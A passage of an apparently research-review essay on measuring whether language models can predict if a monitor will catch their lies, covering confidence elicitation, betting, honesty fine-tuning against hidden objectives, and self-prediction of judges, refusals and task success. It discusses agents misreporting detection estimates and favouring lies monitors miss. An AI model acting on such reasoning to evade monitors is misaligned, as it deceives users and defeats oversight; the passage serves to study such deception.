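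The bias may not always be lenient. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often answer falsely about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes tell the truth. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's, the Qwen models judged its accuracy nearly as well as an uncensored OpenAI model did. Asking them in the original conversation whether their last response contained inaccurate or biased statements worked less well. The larger Qwen model reported more errors in truthful answers, and the smaller one reported errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. The two questions also differed in wording, so placement may not explain the whole difference.

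### Truth, firmness and detection

People use "confidence" to mean two different things. A lawyer may be confident that she can defend her client without being confident that he is innocent. Asad and colleagues separated the two by asking models how likely each answer was to be factually correct (belief) and how well they could defend it if challenged (commitment). The models answered both questions on a ten-step scale, which the researchers converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

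Commitment was higher than belief in deceptive answers, but not in ordinary circumstances. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, answered questions from two deception tests under instructions that didn't ask for falsehoods. Among the answers that the monitor flagged, average commitment exceeded average belief by 0.03 to 0.31 in all eight combinations of model, test and instruction. Among the unflagged answers, average belief was at least slightly higher in all eight.

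Instructions could raise one rating without raising the other. When Asad and colleagues told Qwen to give a false answer that seemed honest, its commitment averaged 0.44 and its belief 0.07 on one set of questions. When they also told it to express maximum certainty and report the highest confidence it could justify, commitment rose to 0.85 while belief fell slightly, to 0.05. Part of that increase must come from Qwen simply following the instruction, but the instruction applied to the belief scale too, and belief didn't rise.

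A model told to answer falsely will say its answer is probably false, so low belief in that condition isn't very surprising. Asad and colleagues partly dealt with this by showing models the same answers in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions. Qwen's and GLM's average beliefs were between 0.16 and 0.56 for flagged answers they hadn't been asked to falsify, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for unflagged answers.

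Asking a model how confident it is may measure its commitment to an answer more than its belief that the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. Later they saw their answers again and chose whether to send them to a user or say "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for confidence on a scale with verbal labels and 0.20 for confidence stated as a number, but only about 0.02 for the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters when answering.

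A tester who asks "How confident are you that this will hold up?" may therefore learn how firmly the agent stands behind its story, which can differ a lot from its chance of being caught. A false claim that all the tests passed is easy to defend to a user who can't see the test log, but a monitor that can see the log will catch it. So the tester should specify in the question what the monitor can read, as well as naming the monitor and the flag. Asking separately whether the message is true and how well the agent could defend it would show whether the detection estimate adds anything to those two answers.

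Commitment may still help predict verdicts when the monitor is a person. Asad and colleagues showed people pairs of deceptive answers to the same question, and in 78 percent of the pairs people said they would be more likely to follow the answer the model was more committed to. Being willing to follow an answer is probably related to failing to detect a lie, though the two aren't the same.

Even a well-worded question may produce ratings that vary too little to be useful. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes small models that report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. On one of Kumaran's question sets, a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, gave a rating of 100 for over 98 percent of its answers. Detection estimates that varied this little would be almost as uninformative about individual lies as Model A's.

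If a model's word probabilities are available, a tester can instead ask it whether the monitor will flag the message and record the probability of "yes". This gives a finer-grained estimate, but not always a better one. Kumaran's letter probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. But when Asad and colleagues used a similar method to identify deceptive answers, it was clearly worse than stated belief in three of four comparisons and about equal in the other. Wording matters too, because a ranking of lies is a poor estimate if it changes when the tester rephrases the question. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* points out that most tests of stated confidence use only one prompt.

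### Choices instead of numbers

A choice can reveal an estimate without anyone asking for it. For example, a tester could let the agent bet that the monitor missed its lie. The agent wins one point if the monitor did miss it and loses $\lambda$ points if the monitor flagged it, and it can always decline. If the agent's detection estimate is $p$, the bet is worth taking when

$$(1-p) - \lambda p \ge 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \le \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

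An agent that accepts the bet when $\lambda$ is 1 but declines it when $\lambda$ is 4 must have an estimate between 0.2 and 0.5, provided it wants points and knows how to pursue them.

Models often fail to meet that condition. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models difficult questions and told them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. A right answer earned one point, and declining to answer earned zero. The models answered almost every question at penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only if the model is at least 99 percent sure.

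On expert-level questions with penalties of 10 or more for wrong answers, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51 percent. Its decisions matched what that confidence implied only 19 percent of the time, and its average score, adjusted for penalty size, was −0.69. It would have scored about zero if it had declined to answer whenever its stated confidence was too low, so its stated confidence was more informative than its decisions. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. An agent that similarly failed to act on its stated confidence might accept every bet that its lie went unnoticed, and a tester who inferred its estimate from those bets would conclude that it put its chance of being caught below 1 percent.

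The size of a model's bet may reveal more about its confidence than its decision to bet. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models stake a fictional currency on their answers. Answers with stakes of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99 percent of the time, while those with tiny stakes were much less reliable. This worked better than a choice between answering and abstaining, perhaps because a model that is reluctant to decline can still bet less.

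Betting rules can be designed so that a model maximizes its expected winnings by stating its true estimate. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) calls such a rule incentive-compatible and describes one based on the Brier score. However, the incentive to avoid small misstatements is weak. Under the Brier score, a model that believes the probability is 0.3 but states 0.2 scores only 0.01 points worse on average than if it had stated its belief, and one that believes 0.5 but states 0.1 scores 0.16 points worse. A model with any other reason to shade its estimate could easily ignore these losses, especially if the money is imaginary.

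Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted a method from research on animals, which can't be asked how confident they are, so models didn't have to give numbers or place bets. In the Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen, and the aim was for the pair to get as many right answers as possible. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should pass on the questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackerman identified those questions with an earlier test, and controlled statistically for clues such as the question's topic and length.

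Many of the models delegated more often on questions they had previously got wrong, but the relation was weak. Across 17 models and four question sets, the correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Ackerman then replaced correctness with a more direct measure of uncertainty, how evenly the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers, and the correlation came close to 0.5 for the best model. Superficial clues often influenced decisions at least as much, and sometimes misled the models. For example, several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

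Here too, the models' habits interfered with their decisions about when to delegate. Some models were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than either member alone, and only on two of the question sets, by 5 and 9 percentage points.

Ackerman's second game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. Ackerman showed a model a question from the earlier test without its old answer, told it that the answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said. In comparison runs, Ackerman told the model only that its earlier response had been lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1,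 GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Ackerman could rule out simpler strategies such as guessing at random. An agent making an estimate before it lies needs a similar ability, since it has to anticipate what it will write.

The models tested in these games are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones generally did better, so current models may be considerably more capable. The games also deal with how confident a model is that it's right, and nobody seems to have built a version about whether it expects to get caught.

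In one version, the tester shows a model two of its lies, one caught and one missed, and asks which one the monitor flagged. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and the share of correct choices over many pairs estimates AUROC directly. This format removes the option of declining and doesn't require the model to use a scale sensibly. However, it doesn't measure calibration or signed error, because the model is told that exactly one of the two lies was caught.

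### When the estimate is another lie

The main objection to this is that a model willing to deceive its user may also deceive the tester. Asking the coding agent how likely the monitor is to flag its message is close to asking whether the message contains anything to flag. An agent that wants to hide its deception has a reason to give a low probability, regardless of what it expects.

Suppose a monitor catches 40 of an agent's 100 lies. The agent can privately rank the lies by how likely each was to be caught, with an AUROC of 0.8, but it reports a 0.02 chance of being caught for every lie. Its reported estimates have an AUROC of 0.5 and a signed error of −0.38. An agent that sincerely believed it was almost never caught would produce the same figures.

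A good score is evidence that the agent can tell which lies were caught, because it can't reliably rank them correctly without some information about which ones were. A bad score may mean that the agent lacks this ability or is hiding it. Reversing its estimates wouldn't hide the ability, though, because an AUROC well below 0.5 also requires information. If the agent in the example reported one minus its private estimate each time, its AUROC would be 0.2.

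A tester can check in several ways whether an agent is reporting its real estimate. She can include cases where the agent has already seen the monitor's verdict, since an agent that still reports 0.02 after seeing a flag isn't giving its real estimate. She can explain that the monitor raises false alarms and ask the same question about honest messages, so that giving a moderate estimate doesn't amount to admitting a lie. She can also compare the agent's stated estimates with its choices, although an agent that wanted to mislead her could make misleading choices too. In a game like Werewolf, a model has less reason to hide its estimate from the experimenter, because the rules require some players to lie and the other players never see the answer. However, lies told on instruction may differ from lies that a model tells on its own initiative.

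### Training models to own up

Another approach is to train the model to answer such questions honestly. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested how far this honesty carries over. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, or trained it further, on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a school-level factual question and then truthfully said whether its answer had been true. Half of the answers were correct and half were false. The conversations contained no secrets, tools or monitors.

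Li and colleagues then gave the model tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. The instructions included a hidden objective and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, the model organised a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. In another, it tutored a user and had to slip in a suspicious link. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had goals beyond helping the user. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having any. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted the hidden objective, and falsely confessed in at most 1 percent of the runs without one. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of confessions that were correct, rose from 0 for the original model to 0.98 for the fine-tuned one.

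Getting the model to describe the objective was harder. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. The fine-tuned model revealed 28 to 100 percent of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. When the instructions also included an innocent cover story, the results held up in three of the four tasks.

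The training worked because of what the examples taught, not just because there was more of it. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on admissions, without also training it to produce the false answers, it no longer revealed any details. They also tried questions that the model consistently got wrong. Admissions that matched its mistaken beliefs carried over substantially, while admissions that matched the facts mostly did not. This control matters because *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* found that training on true answers and training on false answers changed models' behaviour on unrelated honesty tests by the same amount.

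This is limited evidence about concealment, because the hidden objectives were sentences in the model's instructions and a confession only required the model to repeat them. The fine-tuned model also became generally less likely to follow its operator's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, doing so 61 percent of the time instead of 72, so some of the confessions may reflect weaker obedience to the order of secrecy. Objectives that a model acquires through training may be harder to report. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that self-report is severely limited when a behaviour appears only in response to a narrow trigger. Asad and colleagues found something similar in models that others had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as a woman's name. Two of these models reported average beliefs of 0.84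 and 0.87 in their false answers, so asking them about belief did not reveal that the answers were false.

Honesty training doesn't always carry over this well. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained open models to detect lies, but on unfamiliar kinds of lies these models barely beat models that had only been prompted. Lie detection is a different skill, though, since a model can be willing to confess without being good at spotting lies.

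Fine-tuning of the kind Li and colleagues used might also make a model report its detection estimate honestly, but an honest estimate can still be wrong. Their experiment came close to testing this, because a monitor gave every transcript a suspicion score before the interrogation. Asking the model what the monitor had concluded would have produced a detection estimate for each hidden objective. But Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen objectives that are hard for monitors to detect, and the monitor caught almost none of them, so there would have been too few caught cases to compare with the missed ones.

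Training the model on the monitor's verdicts instead would be a mistake. It would probably improve the model's estimates by teaching it which lies the monitor misses, so the test would create the ability it was supposed to measure. Training on admissions of factual mistakes avoids this, though it can still change how the model behaves during the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a separate add-on that is switched on only for questioning, so training the reporter can't affect how the model lies during the task.

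How often a model admits failure can also change by accident. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34 and 49 percent, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. Even tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could change the outcome. A model that stops admitting things after further training may therefore not be doing so strategically, and a tester who has checked how one version of a model reports on itself can't assume that the next version will do the same.

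## How well models predict a verdict on their own work

The closest evidence on how well models can estimate their chance of being caught comes from their predictions of other outcomes: the marks a judge will give their answers, whether they will refuse a request, and whether their code will work. Predicting a judge's marks is the most similar to predicting whether a monitor will flag a text, because in both cases the model has to anticipate how someone else will judge what it wrote.

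### Predicting a judge's scores

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, had Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, answer open-ended requests and then score its own answers. It gave each answer a whole number from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 then scored the answer on the same five attributes without seeing the model's scores. If $E$ is the average gap between the two sets of scores, then

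$$\text{agreement} = \left(1 - \frac{E}{9}\right)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. A model that is off by one point on every attribute scores 0.79, and one that is off by four points scores 0.31.

At this stage the model had seen a few examples of the format but had no training in predicting the judge. Its agreement with the judge was 0.70, 0.52 and 0.50 on three sets of requests, or average errors of roughly 1.5, 2.5 and 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues then trained it on 160 requests, alternating between two steps. One step rewarded answers that were both good and accurately self-scored, and the other taught the model the judge's actual scores. Agreement rose to 0.75, 0.61 and 0.61.

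These numbers are less impressive than they look. Suppose a judge gives nearly every answer a 6, 7 or 8, each equally often. A model that always predicts 7 would be off by two-thirds of a point on average and have an agreement of about 0.86, even though it can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Even if the judge used all ten scores equally often, always predicting 4 would give an agreement of a little over 0.5, while random guesses would give about 0.4. The untrained model therefore beat random guessing on the two harder sets, but it did no better than a constant prediction might have. It may have done worse, since Zhang and colleagues describe the judge's scores as mostly mid-range, which makes a constant prediction more accurate.

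Another of their measures has the same weakness. On a fourth set of requests, the judge's score was among the untrained model's five most probable scores 77 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a random choice of five. But if the judge rarely gave a score outside a particular band of five, a model could get close to 100 percent by always assigning those five the highest probabilities.

Very high and very low scores give better evidence that the model can tell its high-scoring work from its low-scoring work. Before training, it predicted middling scores much better than extreme ones, as a model that always guessed near the middle would. After training, its predictions agreed with the actual scores across the whole range, which a constant guess couldn't achieve. Zhang and colleagues had balanced the training examples so that rare scores appeared often enough for the model to learn from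 them.

In one example, the untrained model overrated a poor answer. A user asked why the browser window in Anki, a flashcard program, kept shutting down. The model suggested clearing cookies and disabling browser extensions, which makes little sense for a desktop program. It gave its answer an 8 for helpfulness, while the judge gave it a 2. The trained model's advice was also mediocre, but the model and the judge both gave it a 5.

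A model trained on one judge's scores might learn only that judge's quirks, so Zhang and colleagues had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, score the same answers.

| Set of requests | GPT-5.4, before and after training | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.61 |
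| WildBench | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.62 |

The gains carried over to both other judges, so the model hadn't just memorised GPT-5.4's habits. Part of the gain could still come from the model learning to give itself lower scores in general. A model that gives its bad answers an 8 will agree better with almost any judge once it lowers its scores, even if it hasn't learned which answers are bad. All three judges are also language models and may share preferences that people don't. A similar experiment with Llama-3-8B, an older Meta model, showed the same pattern, but each condition had only one training run.

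Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *RPRA* that base rates alone can make a model much better at predicting how its answers will be graded. They asked eleven models to predict, before answering a question, whether a judge would grade the answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Small models were typically no better than chance, and reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, were often better. The researchers then gave each model a report card stating its most common past grade on each kind of question. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B's predictions by an average of 55 percentage points over five question sets, and by 91 points on competition mathematics.

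The report card contained nothing about the particular question. A small model graded "bad" on nearly every competition problem can predict its result by recognising a competition problem and repeating that grade. Similarly, a model that learned that a monitor catches nearly all lies about test results could predict the monitor's verdicts just as accurately without knowing which lies would go undetected.

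A quality score also differs from a flag for deception. A judge may mark down an honest answer for being vague, and may give a fluent lie high marks for coherence whether or not the judge believes the lie. Of the five attributes, correctness is closest to detection. If a model knows its statement is false but expects a judge to give it 8 for correctness, it expects the judge to miss the lie. A tester could use this by having a model predict the judge's scores for its own verified lies. Zhang and colleagues didn't test lies, though they warn that their training method could help a model anticipate automated oversight.

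### Predicting a refusal

Models seem much better at predicting whether they will refuse a request. This task is less like predicting detection, because the model forecasts its own behavior rather than someone else's judgment of it. But the outcome is still binary, like whether a response gets flagged, and the main study separates discrimination from bias more carefully than the studies of judges do.

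For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from plainly educational to plainly harmful, and two paraphrases of each request. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each version. They then received the request itself in a new conversation, with no record of the prediction.

The analysis uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. The hit rate $H$ is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of requests it answered after predicting that it would refuse. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9) = 1.28$. Sensitivity $d'$ and bias $c$ are then

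$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A model that predicts 90 percent of its refusals and wrongly predicts refusal for 10 percent of the other requests has a $d'$ of 2.56 and a $c$ of 0, which means no bias. A negative $c$ means that it predicts refusal too readily. Under signal detection theory's usual assumption of two bell curves with equal spread, a $d'$ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, 1 to 0.76, and 2.5 to 0.96.

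Overall, $d'$ ranged from 2.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. This is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.95 to 0.99, far better than any result in the work on detecting or judging lies. But many of the requests were easy. A model needs little insight into itself to predict that it will answer a history question and refuse a request copied from a standard list of harmful ones.

Near the boundary, where a model refused some versions of a request and answered others, $d'$ fell to between 0.5 and 2.1, equivalent to an AUROC of roughly 0.64 to 0.93.

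| Correct predictions | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Model refuses 0–20% of versions | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Accuracy in the two middle rows should be compared with a baseline. With three versions of each request, a refusal rate between 20 and 40 percent means one refusal in three, so a model that always predicted it would answer those requests would be right 67 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 did no better than that. The Claude models beat the baseline by 8 to 12 points in the two rows, so they had some sense, but not much, of which wording would make them refuse. The wrong predictions don't necessarily show a lack of insight because, as Gondil points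 out, behaviour that varies is harder to predict, and part of the variation may be chance.

Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent, and concludes that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. That doesn't follow, because three versions of a request can produce a refusal rate of 33 or 67 percent but nothing in between.

Llama's results show why the study needed two measures. Its $d'$ of 3.29 is about as good as Claude's, but with a $c$ of −0.86 it predicted far too many refusals and had the lowest accuracy of the four models. Like Model B in the scoring example, it ordered the cases well but set its threshold in the wrong place.

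The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 85 percent of its predictions a 5, and 98.3 percent of those were right, compared with about 80 percent of the rest. For Llama, only 76 percent of its most confident predictions were right, while its overall accuracy implies about 94 percent for the others.

Two details also apply to a test on lies. Most mistakes were on requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful", not "borderline", because models almost never refused the borderline ones. A researcher's guess about what is borderline may be wrong, so the hard cases have to be found by measuring outcomes. Accuracy also depends on how the outcome is defined. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, not partial ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 88.9 to 56.8 percent.

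### Predicting success

Models are considerably worse at forecasting whether their work will pass an outside test. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python problems. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem, and separately tried to solve it. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at telling the problems they would solve from the ones they wouldn't (measured by AUROC), but newer and larger models were not generally better at this. The exception was the Claude models, whose overconfidence shrank with each step up in general ability. Their AUROC also appeared to be improving, though most of them still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

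The researchers had to turn off the models' private reasoning for these short problems, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem while predicting whether it could. So they also tested ten models on 499 longer repair tasks in real software projects, asking for a new estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnets at first got better at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but later became worse at it than when they started. They quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence also slowly rose on the tasks they were failing. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

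*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar overconfidence on 100 harder repair tasks. The estimates came from separate copies of the model that had written the repair. One copy saw only the task, another saw the finished repair, and a third saw the repair and was told to look for bugs before answering.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
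|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After seeing the repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After hunting for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After seeing the repair | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After hunting for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the repair didn't help any of the three models tell good repairs from bad ones, and may have made them worse at it. AUROC fell for all three, but the drop is too small to be statistically significant with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reader. In one task where the repair failed, the copy that saw only the assignment identified the main risk, that the programmer would have to know an exact setting in another program, and estimated a 45 percent chance of success. The copy that saw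 the finished code judged its logic sound and estimated 82 percent.

The same could happen with a lie. If rereading the lie mostly shows the model a smooth story, its estimate after lying could be less accurate than one made before. Looking for bugs is the counterpart of looking for whatever gives a lie away, and in this study it reduced overconfidence in all three models. However, it lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for working and failing repairs, so they became more accurate on average but no better at ranking working repairs above failing ones. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for failing repairs, though again the differences could be due to chance.

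When Kaddour and colleagues showed a copy of the model work that was only partly done, its confidence usually fell as the work went on, whereas the Sonnets' confidence rose. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three-quarters, which is below its true success rate. The estimate fell by nearly as much on tasks that ended in failure as on those that ended in success, so the drop did little to help predict which tasks would fail. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a copy that was only reviewing it. Models tend to go easy on work that the conversation presents as their own, which could explain part of the contrast.

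This overconfidence might extend to deception, since getting a lie past a monitor is also a task a model can fail at. Models would then underestimate their chance of being caught, but this is a guess. A coding agent that overrates its repair is wrong about the repair, whereas a liar knows the statement is false and could only be wrong about how the reader will respond. Barkan and colleagues suggest running their measurement on tasks where models try to hide something from a monitor, which would test this more directly.

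### Knowing the task and knowing the attempt

A model whose forecasts of success have a good AUROC may be able to identify hard tasks or detect that the current attempt is going badly, or it may just have learned that long attempts tend to fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these explanations. Hathidara trained a small Qwen agent on three sets of simulated tasks, including household chores and online shopping. The agent had to state at each step the chance that the whole attempt would succeed, and was rewarded using a Brier score. With training, its AUROC on recorded attempts rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

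A crude formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86, beating the trained agent on two of the three sets. After Hathidara controlled for those two clues, the trained agent's AUROC was 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, against roughly 0.5 for the untrained version. So the training taught the agent something beyond the two clues, but a large part of the headline figure came from them, and they had nothing to do with whether it was working well.

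Hathidara then had the agent attempt the same task several times, so that some attempts succeeded and others failed. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It had much more trouble telling its successful attempts at a task from its failed ones.

Lies have the same two levels, and a pooled score does not separate them. Suppose an agent tells 50 lies about test results, of which the monitor catches 40, and 50 lies about its reasons for a decision, of which the monitor catches 10. The agent estimates a 0.8 chance of being caught for every lie of the first kind and 0.2 for every lie of the second. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 100 lies is 0.80. Within either kind, its AUROC is 0.5, so its estimates do not indicate which 10 lies about test results went undetected.

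An agent that knows which kinds of lie a monitor tends to miss can choose lies that are less likely to be caught. But it needs more than the average detection rate for a kind of lie to tell whether the monitor missed the one it just told. A test can separate these two abilities by collecting many lies of each kind and comparing caught lies only with missed lies of the same kind.

### What costly failures taught

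An agent could also learn to predict verdicts from experience, as arrested offenders do. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in sequence, each for solving a different Python problem. A contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Before each one, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it was then told whether it had succeeded, and it could see the whole history when making later decisions. The researchers chose the problems so that half were solvable, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

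GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to do better. But every model remained overconfident, still putting its average chance of success above 50 percent after repeated failures.

The successful models' discrimination barely improved either. They made more money mainly by turning down more of the contracts they already rated lowest. Suppose a model rates half of its contracts 0.9 and half 0.7, when the true success rates are 70 and 30 percent. If it accepts them all, it breaks even. If a few losses make it refuse everything below 0.8, it earns 20 cents per contract offered, though it has learned nothing new about which problems are hard. Similarly, being visibly caught a few times might steer a deceptive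 model towards its safer lies without making it any better at judging which lies are safe.

Barkan and colleagues found that models' choices were approximately rational given their inflated estimates, while Wang and colleagues found that models answered almost every question however large the penalty for a mistake. Both findings can hold because the studies used different standards. Barkan and colleagues estimated a cut-off for each model from its own choices at each level of winnings, and checked that it mostly accepted contracts above the cut-off and declined those below. Wang and colleagues asked whether models used the cut-off that would earn the most points. A cautious model can meet the first standard without meeting the second. Barkan and colleagues also used only one size of penalty, so their experiment couldn't show whether models adjust when the stakes change. A tester can infer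 detection estimates from bets only if models do adjust.

### When admitting more means doing better

A model's forecasts can be informative about its own work but misleading when used to compare models. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave twelve models three facts about an invented user and asked for text such as a dating profile or a description of the user's home. The models had to invent many details, such as a minimalist flat for a software engineer. Each model then classified every claim about the user in its own reply as supported or unsupported, using four finer categories. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as an outside judge, also classified the claims. A human checked 400 of its decisions and agreed with 95 percent of them on whether the claim was supported.

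Models that labeled a smaller share of their own claims unsupported tended to have a larger share that the judge found unsupported. Qwen3-8B labeled 13 percent of its claims unsupported, the lowest share of the twelve models, while the judge found 49 percent unsupported, the highest share. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 labeled 58 percent of its claims unsupported, and the judge found 43 percent. The rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

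With only twelve models, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true relation could be strongly negative or absent. Sun and colleagues call the result exploratory. It depends heavily on the two models that admitted least, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini. Recalculating from the published rates without them gives −0.33, which could easily arise by chance with ten models. The judge's rates all fell between 35 and 49 percent, so small differences determine the models' order.

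Still, Sun and colleagues plausibly suggest that some models judge their own claims more strictly than others do, so a model's self-reported rate reflects its standard more than its behaviour. Detection estimates could have the same problem. If one model estimates its average chance of being caught at 10 percent and another at 60, the second isn't necessarily easier to catch, or better at recognising when it has been caught.

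Within a single model, the self-audits did help predict the judge's verdict. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model admitted a larger share of unsupported claims in the replies where the judge also found more than usual. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, and eight of the twelve models reached at least 0.75. But these scores pool six kinds of task. The judge found 58 percent of claims unsupported in descriptions of the user's home and 27 percent in gift suggestions, so a model that simply admitted more unsupported claims whenever it described a home would have scored above chance, even if its self-audits couldn't distinguish one home description from another.

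## Whether models know themselves or only AI systems in general

A model that correctly predicts it will give in when a user pushes back may know something about itself. Or it may know only that AI assistants tend to give in, in which case another model could have made the same prediction. When a model predicts whether it will be caught, it can also draw on its training text, which contains plenty of evidence about how readers react. It doesn't need to know anything about itself to guess that a reviewer will doubt the claim "all tests passed" when no log is attached.

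Privileged access is knowledge a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives a human example, in which Alice sits in class and knows she is thinking about her unwell grandmother, but nobody watching her knows this.

If a model uses general knowledge to estimate whether its lies will be detected, whoever runs the monitor can get much the same estimates from another model, find out which lies a deceiver would consider safe, and check those more carefully. The operator couldn't do this if the estimates came from the model's privileged access to itself.

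There is a reason to expect privileged access to matter less for detection than for other forecasts. A monitor that reads only the transcript can't react to anything else about the liar, so for a given monitor

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{transcript, internal state}) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{transcript})$$

If a monitor reads only the transcript, an ideal forecaster who has the transcript and knows the monitor can't predict any better whether it will catch a lie by looking inside the model. Knowledge from inside the model can help if the monitor also checks something outside the transcript. A model that knows it invented a test result can expect the test log to contradict it, while an outsider who has seen only the message can't be sure. Such knowledge can also help before the lie is written, when the model may have a better idea than anyone else of what it is about to write. Real forecasters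 are far from ideal, so a model might still find its own lies easier to judge.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour. If it does, it should predict that behaviour better than a different model can, even when both are trained on the same examples of it.

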